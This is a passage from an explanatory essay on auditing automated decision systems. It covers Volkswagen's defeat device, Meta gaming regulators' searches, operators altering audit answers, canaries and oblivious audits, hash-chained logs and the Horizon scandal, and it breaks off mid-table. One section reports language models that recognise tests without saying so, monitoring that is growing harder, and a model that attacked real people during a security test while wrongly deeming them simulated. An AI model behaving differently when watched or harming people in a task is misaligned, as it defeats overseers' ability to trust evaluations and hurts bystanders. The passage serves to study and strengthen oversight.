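The department has since got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It names algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

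Stricter enforcement could lead to many more published audits. It could also correct wrong baselines and unsuitable test data. But the median cut-off, the 2 percent exception and the pooling of employers' data are part of the city's rules, so an employer could satisfy even a strict inspector with an audit that provides little information about its own applicants.

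## Systems that can recognise a test

Every test depends on the system behaving the same way in the test as it does in use, an assumption that test reports rarely mention. Suppose an auditor sends the benefits office 1,000 pairs of claims that differ only in nationality, and the two claims in every pair get the same score. She can apply this result to real claimants only if the program treats their claims like hers. A dishonest programmer could add a rule that gives equal scores to any two claims that match in everything except nationality. Real claims almost never come in such pairs, so the rule would rarely affect a claimant, and the program would pass the test however harshly it scored foreigners.

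Comparing hashes would not expose a program that recognises a test and behaves differently during it, because the audited program is the same as the one in use. Carmakers have used this trick, and the Volkswagen case is the best documented.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

Before a car model goes on sale, a laboratory measures its exhaust. The car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a speed prescribed for each second. The American city-driving test, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. The procedure is public and the same for everyone, so that any laboratory can repeat it and no manufacturer gets an easier test. But manufacturers therefore also know exactly what a car will do while regulators are measuring it.

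American law prohibits "defeat devices", which make emission controls less effective in normal driving. In 2017, Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, described the one in Volkswagen's diesel cars. It was part of the software in the engine's control unit, which the supplier Bosch had built. The later versions worked roughly like this:

1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The permitted ranges were so wide that ordinary trips met them too. If all the values were in range, the car started in test mode.
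2. The software kept track of the time and the distance travelled.
3. It compared the distance with up to seven stored profiles. Each profile gave the shortest and longest distance that a car could have covered by that moment in a particular official test.
4. If the distance fell outside a profile's range even once, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the trip.
5. When it had ruled out every profile, it switched to road mode.

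Suppose a test profile requires a car to have travelled between 4 and 5 kilometres after ten minutes (the numbers are invented). A commuter's car that has covered only 2 kilometres in heavy traffic is outside that range, so it can't be undergoing that test.

The software kept the car in test mode until the driving ruled out a test. If a commuter happened to follow a test profile, the car only ran cleaner for a while, but switching to road mode in the laboratory could have exposed the manufacturer.

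In road mode, the software could change how much exhaust the car fed back into the engine. Feeding back more exhaust reduces nitrogen oxides, a harmful pollutant, but produces more soot, which strains the car's filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, not the required 120,000. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

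### Measurements on the road

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring cars' emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had commissioned them to test three diesel cars. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that they fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also had laboratory tests at a facility run by California's air regulator.

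The report calls the cars A, B and C. The university later confirmed in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that the two with high emissions were Volkswagens. The third was a BMW X5, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the five routes | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory (limit about 0.043 g/km) |
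|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km |
| B (Volkswagen) | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km |
| C (BMW X5) | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on a hilly rural route | No laboratory test |

Car A therefore emitted between 0.65 and 1.5 grams per kilometre on the road, roughly 30 to 70 times as much as in the laboratory.

These figures did not prove that anyone had cheated. The researchers had checked the cars for fault codes, and they measured with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones. But steep hills demand more of an engine than the official test does, and even car B met the limit at a steady speed on flat highway. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. Their measurements showed that the laboratory results for two of them did not hold on the road, but did not explain why.

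The federal and Californian regulators investigated and demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained a defeat device, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The scheme covered about a dozen models over at least six years. The contract for the road study that exposed it was worth about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

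An auditor of the benefits office can likewise compare the scores of her test claims with those of similar real claims. As with the cars, a difference could have an innocent cause, such as an update between the test and the real decisions.

### Why the code showed what the laboratory had missed

Reduced to its logic, the Volkswagen software contained a rule like this:

```
if the trip has left every test profile:   use road settings
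otherwise:                                 use test settings
```

A car that follows an official test never meets the first condition for using the road settings, so a laboratory won't see those settings at work however often it repeats the test. The code contains both the test and road settings, so anyone who can read it can compare them.

The programmer Felix Domke, who owned a Volkswagen Sharan, was one of the first outsiders to find code that recognises an emissions test. In *A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate*, Domke (2015) explains that he bought a control unit similar to his car's on eBay for about 150 euros, extracted its software and found the code. He then confirmed its effect on his own car. While the car followed the European test on rollers, it injected an acceptable amount of the fluid that breaks down nitrogen oxides. When it departed from the test, the injection stopped immediately.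 Domke warns against concluding that the car never injected the fluid on the road, because he had not measured how the road settings behaved in general.

His experiment suggests that laboratories could have detected the software by driving a pattern that matched no official test. But they would have needed a reason to try this, and results from improvised tests are harder to compare between cars.

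Contag and colleagues automated the search for the code. Their tool, CurveDiff, examines a firmware image, which is a copy of the software installed in a control unit:

1. It finds the standard function that reads a value from a stored curve.
2. It looks for pairs of calls to this function that use the same input but different curves.
3. It checks whether the program compares another value with both results, as it would to see if a distance lies between a minimum and a maximum.
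4. It compares the stored curves with the official test cycles.

The researchers analysed 926 images and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them. In 247 images, the tool also confirmed that the check's result affected the settings for feeding exhaust back into the engine. Volkswagen would have struggled to give an innocent reason for curves that follow official emissions tests so closely.

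Bosch's documentation calls the check a "customer-specific acoustic condition", so a search for the word "emissions" would have missed it. Contag and colleagues knew what to look for because of the scandal, Domke's work and technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. An auditor without such hints would have a great deal of code to search, since an expensive car can contain 100 million lines.

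The code also showed how the device had developed. The first version with distance profiles dates from May 2007 and has five. Four images from December 2014 also check the angle of the steering wheel, which drivers turn on the road but not on rollers. By then California's regulator was investigating Volkswagen's emissions.

### The timer in the Fiat 500X

Software can also pass a test without recognising it. Contag and colleagues examined the diesel Fiat 500X by hand and found two sets of rules for cleaning the exhaust trap that collects nitrogen oxides, but no distance profiles. The documentation labels one set "real driving" and the other "homologation", meaning official approval. The homologation rules can start a cleaning only in the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine starts. After that, only the real driving rules can start one, and the car cleans the trap less often. The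 official European test took just under 20 minutes, so it ended before this change.

Fiat Chrysler said in February 2016 that its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. This may have been literally true, because a timer does not detect anything and works the same way on every trip. Contag and colleagues nevertheless considered the timer a defeat device. Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged having one when they published their study.

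CurveDiff can't find this timer because it looks only for stored driving profiles, so the 520 images in which it found nothing may still contain other tricks. Such tricks can be very simple. In the early 1990s, General Motors sold Cadillacs that polluted more when the air conditioning was on, and official tests at the time took place with it off. The company had wanted to stop the engines from stalling, but it still had to pay $11 million and recall the cars.

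Decision software could use similar signals. An auditor's test claims might all arrive through one login, outside office hours, from addresses that don't exist. She can spread them over several weeks and use realistic details, but she can't rule out that the program uses a signal she hasn't thought of. A timer would be harder to counter, because she would have to keep testing for longer than the operator expected.

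### Meta and the Japanese regulators

People can also recognise a test and prepare for it, without any special rule in the software. In December 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In 2024, Japanese regulators were worried about fraudulent advertisements on both platforms, and Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Carrier Management (2025), a trade publication that carried the Reuters report, describes Meta's response.

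Staff at Meta realised that the regulators were searching the Ad Library, the company's public database of advertisements, to judge how well Meta was dealing with scams. The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam advertisements. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such advertisements a week, and on the last four days of the effort they found none. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule.

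Meta then used the method in other markets, including the United States, Europe and India. It compiled lists of keywords for each country "to mimic what regulators may search for", according to Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). It also changed the library so that every new search triggered another fraud check on the advertisements it returned, which meant that a regulator's search could lead Meta to remove the fraudulent advertisements the regulator was looking for.

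Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that removing scam advertisements from the library was not misleading, because the company also removed them from its platforms. He argued that fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams on the platforms, and said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50 percent in a year. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater".

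Stone is right that the deletions protected some users, but the regulators could no longer use their searches to estimate how many scams remained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 scam advertisements are running and the regulators' keywords turn up 300. If Meta deletes those 300, the regulators see a fall of 100 percent when the true fall is 3 percent. The drop in user reports is better evidence because it does not depend on the regulators' keywords, but Meta supplied the figure. The regulators could have asked a random group of Japanese users to record the advertisements they saw, a check that Meta would have found much harder to anticipate.

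### Two altered answers

If an auditor can test a system only through its operator, the operator can change the system's answers. This requires no rule in the deployed system, so even a complete inspection of the code might not reveal it. Godinot and colleagues calculated how many answers an operator would have to change to pass a test for equal selection rates.

The hiring tool selected 60 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women, a gap of 5 percentage points. If the law allows a gap of 4 points, the operator can make the tool pass by misreporting two of the 400 decisions. Reporting two of the selected men as rejected lowers the men's rate from 30 to 29 percent, which reduces the gap to 4 points.

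In general, an operator that wants to reduce a gap of d to the permitted ε has to change at least

m = (|d| − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up, where n_min is the number of people in the smaller group. Here that is (0.05 − 0.04) × 200 = 2. Uneven groups make cheating even easier. If the auditor had sent 360 applications from men and 40 from women, a single changed answer about a woman would have moved the women's rate by 2.5 points.

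### Canaries

An auditor can try to catch altered answers with canaries, which are test inputs whose true output she already knows. For example, she might have submitted some of the applications earlier through the tool's public website. If the operator now gives a different answer to one of them, she has caught it. (She first has to rule out innocent explanations, such as an update to the tool.)

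If she includes k canaries among n questions and the operator alters m answers, Godinot and colleagues put her chance of catching it at

P = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where q is the probability that the operator fails to recognise a canary. With 400 questions, two altered answers and 20 perfectly disguised canaries (q = 1), this is 1 − (1 − 2/400)^20, or about 9.5 percent. If the operator recognises half the canaries, her chance falls to about 5 percent.

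The formula is an approximation that works well when there are few canaries. By an exact count, she would need about 310 canaries among the 400 questions to have a 95 percent chance of catching two altered answers. An auditor who already knew that many true answers would have little need for the operator's answers. Canaries are also hard to disguise, because an operator that keeps records of its public website can look up which questions it has answered before.

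### Hiding the questions

The operator in this example can get away with two changes because it knows exactly which 400 applications count. Godinot and colleagues propose an oblivious audit, in which it doesn't know:

1. The auditor and the operator agree on a large set of candidate questions, say 20,000 applications.
2. The operator runs its tool on all of them and sends the auditor a short code that binds it to the answers without revealing them.
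3. The auditor secretly picks 4,000 of the applications at random and retrieves only those answers.
4. She calculates the gap from them.

The third step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching an entry from a database without revealing which one. Suppose the database holds the answers 1, 0 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. She sends encrypted versions of the numbers 0, 0 and 1. The operator can't read them, but this kind of encryption lets it multiply each one by the matching answer and add up the results. The total, 0×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 1, is the third answer, and only the auditor can decrypt it. The operator also benefits, because the auditor sees only the 4,000 answers she asked for and so learns less about its model.

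To cheat, the operator now has to reduce the gap across the whole candidate set, and by more than the limit requires, because a random selection may show a larger gap than the full set. Godinot and colleagues prove that it will pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ if it removes enough of the gap by altering

m = (|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

answers, where N_min is the size of the smaller group among the candidates and n_min its size among the questions the auditor picks.

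Suppose both groups are equally large, the true gap is 12 points and the limit is 10. In an ordinary audit with 4,000 known questions, the operator has to alter 40 answers, or 1 percent, to pass, and 20 perfect canaries would catch this 18 percent of the time. In the oblivious audit, according to the formula, the operator has to alter about 860 answers, or 4.3 percent of the candidates, for a 95 percent chance of passing, and the canaries would catch this 59 percent of the time.

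But the theorem gives a number of altered answers that is sufficient for the operator, and fewer would also work. With selection rates near 50 percent, a standard estimate of sampling error suggests that about 430 would be enough, with a 35 percent chance of detection. An operator willing to fail half the time could alter only 200, which is again 1 percent of the answers. The canaries would then be no more likely to detect it than in the ordinary audit. The method therefore works best against an operator that can't risk failing.

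Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three public datasets, assuming that the operator fails to recognise 80 percent of the canaries. The table shows four of their seven comparisons, with 50 canaries in each:

| Data and groups | True gap | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Altered answers, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, oblivious |
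|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, by race | 16.4 points | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Criminal defendants, by gender | 14.8 points | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 2.8 points | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Social media posts, by language | 0.8 points | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The oblivious audit roughly doubled the share of answers that the operator had to alter, but this depends on how much of the gap the operator is assumed to hide. The operator hides half the gap in the ordinary audit, while the numbers reported for the oblivious audit match an operator that removes all of it. For race, for example, 16.4 percent of the 947 defendants in the smaller group is about 155, and the reported number is 156. An operator that accepted a higher risk of failing could alter fewer answers and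 would be harder to catch. In the social media data, the gap is so small and the groups so uneven that neither audit offers much protection.

The cryptography adds little overhead. Retrieving one answer from a 128-kilobyte database, which has room for about a million yes/no answers, took about a millisecond and 8 kilobytes of data. Retrieving one from an 8-gigabyte database took 3.6 seconds. These times exclude preparation, during which the operator must also run its tool on every candidate.

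The operator still knows that all 20,000 candidates belong to an audit, so it could answer them with a fairer model than the one its customers get. Only the canaries could reveal this. In principle, an auditor could instead send encrypted applications that the operator's model can process but nobody at the company can read. Godinot and colleagues consider this too slow and restrictive for now. A regulator would also have to compel operators to take part, since a company that means to cheat is unlikely to volunteer.

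### Language models that suspect a test

Large language models can recognise tests even though nobody has written a rule for it. Anthropic looked for signs of this in the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, that activity linked the idea of being tested to a choice the model made. The share for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 36 percent. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, but it is hard to say how much weaker. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Developers can also watch a model while it is in use, typically by having a second model review its actions and reasoning. The UK AI Security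 Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests some models before their release. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), these tests indicate that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

An auditor can't rely on a model to mention its suspicions. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but said so in only 2.3 percent of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Bad behaviour in a test remains important evidence, even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. In July 2026, during a UK AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding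 its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

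## What logs can prove about a single decision

A claimant whose payment has stopped usually cares more about her own case than about averages. She may wonder, as Kroll and colleagues put it, whether a rule picked her out or an official did so on a whim. An auditor can't settle this by testing the program today, because the program, its settings and the claimant's records may have changed since the decision. The auditor needs a log, a record that the system writes as it works.

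### What the log has to contain

Suppose the benefits office sent a claim to an investigator on 3 March. To reconstruct that decision, the auditor needs six things from the log:

| What to record | Entry for this claim |
|---|---|
| Input | Rent of €900 from the form, income of €850 from the tax authority, the postcode, and every other field the program read |
| Program version | The hash of the program file |
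| Settings | Cut-off of 80, 15 points for risk areas, and the list of risk areas used that day |
| Random seed | None |
| Output | Score of 85, refer to an investigator |
| Human override | None (a clerk confirmed the referral at 11:02) |

A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, and the same seed always produces the same choices. The benefits program makes no random choices, but if the office also investigated a random 1 percent of low-scoring claims, the auditor would need the seed to reproduce the selection.

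With these entries, she can replay the decision:

1. She finds the archived program whose hash matches the one in the log.
2. She loads the logged settings and inputs.
3. She runs the program. The claim gets 20 points because the rent exceeds the income, 15 for the postcode and 50 from other rules, a total of 85.
4. She compares this with the logged score and with what the office did.

She can also change one input at a time. The claimant says her income was €950. With that figure, the rent no longer exceeds the income, the score falls to 65, and the office would have paid. The referral therefore depended on the income figure. The replay can't show which figure is right, but a payslip might.

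The log has to contain the income the program received, not just a reference to the tax authority's file. If the authority corrected the file in April, a replay in June that fetched the income again would produce a score of 65, and the auditor might wrongly suspect the office of changing the score.

If a language model labeled the claim, the log also has to contain that label, as with Grok's labels on X. The auditor can then replay everything except the model's judgment. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since 50,000 claims a year at 10 kilobytes each take up 500 megabytes.

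### Three ways a log can fail

Even a detailed log can mislead an auditor:

- **The log lacks the event.** A supervisor phones the clerk and tells him to refer the claim. The log shows only a routine confirmation.
- **Someone has altered the record.** After the claimant complains, an employee changes the logged income from €950 to €850 and the score from 65 to 85.
- **The record is true but does not explain the outcome.** The log correctly shows an income of €850, but not that the tax authority had confused two people with the same name.

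A successful replay does not rule out any of these. In the second case, the employee changed the income and adjusted the score to match it, so the replay would confirm the false entry.

### How a chain of hashes exposes later edits

The office can make later edits detectable by computing each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. A change to one entry then changes every hash after it.

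In a toy version, the logging system multiplies the previous entry's fingerprint by 7, adds the new entry's claim number and score, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so the system uses 0 in place of the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after changing the second score to 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 101, score 42 | 143 | 143 |
| Claim 102, score 85 | 7 × 143 + 102 + 85 = 1188, so 188 | 7 × 143 + 102 + 65 = 1168, so 168 |
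| Claim 103, score 30 | 7 × 188 + 103 + 30 = 1449, so 449 | 7 × 168 + 103 + 30 = 1309, so 309 |

The third entry's fingerprint changed from 449 to 309, even though nobody edited that entry. Deleting the second entry would also change the fingerprint, to 134. A real log would use SHA-256, because with the toy formula anyone can find other entries that produce 449.

The chain offers no protection if the office keeps all of it, because an employee who edits an entry can recompute every later hash. So the office has to send the latest hash to someone outside, such as the auditor, every evening. If the auditor received 449 and later computes 309, she knows that somebody has changed the log. She can use the hashes from earlier evenings to find the day on which the altered entry was made.

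But the chain protects only what the office put into it. If the program calculated 65 and wrote 85, the hashes preserve the 85. If no one logged the supervisor's phone call, the hashes won't reveal the omission. An employee can also change the day's entries before the office sends out the evening's hash.

Records that other people hold can reveal some of these faults. The auditor can compare the number of log entries with the number of claims that arrived by post and online. The office can give every claimant a receipt listing the data it received. It can also publish commitments to its inputs and outputs, which the next section explains.

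### What Horizon recorded

The most serious known failure of computer records as evidence involved Horizon, an accounting and sales system run by the technology company Fujitsu, which the British Post Office introduced in its branches around 2000. Subpostmasters ran the branches under contract, and the Post Office generally held them responsible if a branch had less cash or stock than Horizon calculated it should have. Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

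After a group of subpostmasters sued the Post Office, the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019) examined how reliable the Horizon system had been and which records the Post Office had used. Fujitsu kept audit data that included the keys pressed in the branch, and nobody was supposed to change this data once the system had written it. In disputes, however, the Post Office usually relied on management data from other systems, such as Credence.

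The Post Office's Credence records and the audit data could contradict each other. In October 2012, a customer at the Lepton branch paid a phone bill of £76.09. According to Credence, the subpostmaster then reversed the payment, so the Post Office charged him £76.09. He paid, but he denied reversing anything and brought in a forensic accountant. The audit data showed that he was right. Credence did not record every keystroke, so it was a poor guide to what he had done.

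The Post Office argued that it could not consult the audit data for every correction to a branch's accounts. In many years it issued more than 100,000 corrections, and Fujitsu charged for requests above a yearly allowance. Fraser accepted this argument for routine corrections but saw no good reason to ignore the best evidence in a serious dispute, especially a criminal case.

Fraser mentions gaps and duplicate entries even in the audit store, and a log of keystrokes may include some that nobody made. In 2001, several branches reported "phantom transactions". Engineers who visited one branch saw them happen, and a Fujitsu employee observed what looked like screen presses on a machine left on overnight, with no sign that anyone had touched it. Fujitsu nevertheless closed the case with the finding "no fault in product", which Fraser rejected. A log of those presses could have accurately recorded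 the signals the machine received even if the subpostmaster never touched the screen.

In other cases, the accounts showed a loss but not its cause. In late 2010, a branch returned 137 savings stamps worth £685 because the Post Office had withdrawn them from sale. A bug put the stamps back into the branch's accounts twice, and by January the branch appeared to be missing £1,370. Someone reading only the accounts could have mistaken this for theft.

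The records also lacked the subpostmasters' objections. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and its chief architect testified that this was deliberate. A subpostmaster who seemed to have accepted a shortfall may have had no other option on the screen.

### Changes from outside the branch

Fraser found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. At the trial, Horizon's chief architect confirmed that an inserted transaction could look as if the subpostmaster had made it.

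Fujitsu had no log of what staff with these powers did before 2009. From then until July 2015, the log recorded only when they logged on and off. The experts on both sides agreed that even the later logs were of little use. Staff used one especially powerful role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or almost once every working day. Nobody could establish how many of those sessions changed a branch's accounts.

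These findings do not show that remote access caused any particular shortfall, and Fraser did not decide individual cases. But if several people can write to an account and nobody records who wrote what, an entry can't prove that the subpostmaster made it. A chain of hashes would not have solved this problem, because it would have protected inserted transactions along with genuine ones.

Fraser concluded there was a "material risk" of Horizon causing branch shortfalls until 2017, when a more reliable version replaced the earlier ones. The Post Office's own expert accepted there was strong evidence that at least 12 bugs had caused lasting errors in branch accounts.

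### How courts treat computer records

Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English or Welsh criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Parliament repealed this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless evidence suggests otherwise, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. If the defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working correctly.

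In practice, a defendant can rarely get the necessary evidence. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that it is unlikely to be available without access to the system. Subpostmasters could see their transaction logs for only 42 days, later extended to 60, and the data they had was not enough to investigate the underlying faults.

The presumption saves courts a lot of work. The UK government warns that the old requirement, if restored, might now cover every text message and email. It proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding evidence that a device merely captures. It classed breathalyser readings as captured evidence, although a breathalyser calculates its result. A test based on whether the defendant disputes the record might work better than one based on the type of device, since few people dispute the contents of a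 text message.

### The inquiry and law reform

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 subpostmasters' convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. A public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It covers compensation and the effects on the victims, which Williams called "disastrous" (summarized in Post Office Horizon Inquiry, 2025). Williams also concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty, The Independent reports. The other five volumes will cover the history of Horizon from the beginning. In July 2026, Williams wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that they were still some months from completion.

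The government asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords to restore the pre-2000 requirement, according to *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Hansard shows that in March she proposed abolishing the presumption and having court rules set out how to challenge computer evidence. Peers in that debate expected the government to change the rules of criminal procedure but keep the presumption. Hansard also records Baroness Kidron asking how people could make their case "without having proper access to the system" that produced the evidence. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included rules to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for admitting computer evidence, a much smaller step than abolishing the presumption.

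The Post Office has opposed an appeal by the family of a subpostmaster convicted on evidence from Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the victims, said in the March debate that the Post Office "seems to be carrying on the argument that the computer cannot be wrong".

### Uber drivers ask for their own data

People can sometimes obtain an operator's records without going to court. Under British and EU data protection law, anyone can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used such requests to study how Uber sets pay and prices in Britain.

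Until early 2023, Uber took a fixed share of each fare, first 20 percent and later 25 percent. It then introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid, and Uber forbade them to ask.

The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requests data on drivers' behalf. They gathered records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024 from 258 drivers. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver. The files had no common number linking payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by time. Drivers helped the researchers choose what to measure, and 15 of them attended a workshop.

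| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, counting waiting time (adjusted for inflation) | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, not counting waiting time (adjusted for inflation) | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Fares left to Uber after paying the driver, per hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, and leave out drivers' costs such as fuel. Of the 114 drivers with records from both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

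Before the study appeared, an Uber spokesman had answered similar complaints by saying that very high shares were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that Uber's share had been stable for years. The study partly supports this, since Uber's mean share was still 25 percent. But Uber took a larger percentage of the fare on expensive trips. If it keeps 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, its average share per trip is 25 percent, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34 percent.

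Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their 258 volunteers are a small part of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and that people with complaints may have been more likely to join. They also can't tell how much of the fall in pay dynamic pricing caused, because demand and the number of drivers changed as well. The last row of the table needs caution because it compares the period from 2020 to early 2022 with the period from March 2023 to October 2024, and the study mentions no adjustment for inflation, which was high in between.

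The evidence that pay became less predictable is weaker still. The researchers trained models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. Binns and colleagues see this as a sign that drivers' experience had lost its value. Yet a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 for 2023 and 0.83 for 2024, so some old patterns still held.

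A change in Uber's files may have contributed to the odd result for 2022. For a year from February 2022, the "original fare" field no longer contained the passenger's fare. The researchers left that period out of their analysis of Uber's share for this reason, but if the field was among the 60 or more variables in their prediction models, it could have distorted the scores. A log therefore needs a dated description of its fields, or an auditor may misread accurate entries.

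Like Amsterdam's totals, these records came from the operator being examined. Drivers and passengers helped confirm what the fare field meant, and one driver at the workshop recalled earning £32 from a trip for which the passenger had paid £64. Such outside evidence is scarce, but it can reveal an entry that was false when it was recorded.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems once its rules for them take effect. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide on benefits, so the requirement would probably cover a benefits model that learned its rule from past cases. A program with only hand-written rules may fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

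Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor its operation. The Act lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the inputs that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

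The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, set a different period.

These duties mainly address missing events, and only in part. A benefits office might log each score and its time but not the income figure used to calculate it. Nobody could then replay the decision. Article 12 does not require chained hashes or copies held by outsiders, so it does little to expose an operator that edits its own log. It also does not require a record of why an input was wrong or why the rule exists.

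Six months may also be too short. If the office flagged a claim on 3 March and the investigator rejected it in October, the log of the original score could be deleted before the claimant appealed. A regulator could reasonably insist that an "appropriate" period last at least until the appeal deadline.

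## Proving that a secret rule was followed

An auditor who replays a decision from a log has to see the program and the claimant's data. The benefits office may not want to show the program to claimants, since cheats could exploit it. A claimant can still ask for evidence that the office decided her case by the same rule as everyone else's, and that it set this rule before it knew who would apply. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity. They also require that each decision can be reproduced from the rule and the inputs, and that nobody with an interest in the outcome controls any random choices.

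### Sealing the rule

A commitment lets an office publicly fix its choice of program while keeping the program secret. In January, for example, the office computes a short value and an opening key from its program file. It prints the value in a newspaper and keeps the key. The value is hiding, meaning nobody can work out the program from it, and binding, meaning the office can't later find a different program that fits it. If a court demands the program in October, the office hands over the file and the key, and the court checks them against the printed value.

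A plain hash binds the office to a value but does not always hide that value. If the office published the hash of a claimant's score, anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched. The office therefore attaches a long random number to the score before hashing the two together, and this number becomes part of the opening key.

The office could still commit to gibberish, or claim to have lost the key. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could then assume the missing file would have hurt the office's case, as American courts may do when a party destroys evidence. But the court would discover the problem only when it asked for the file, perhaps years later. With a zero-knowledge proof, the office can show straight away that the file it committed to contains a working rule and that it used this rule.

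### Checking a sum without seeing the numbers

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him, and a friend wants to convince him that their colours differ. He puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

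Proofs about software use arithmetic on commitments. In a toy version, the office commits to a number m by picking a random key k, calculating 2^m × 3^k, and publishing the remainder after division by 23. Suppose a claim has 4 points and a secret rule adds 3:

| Secret number | Key | Calculation | Published remainder |
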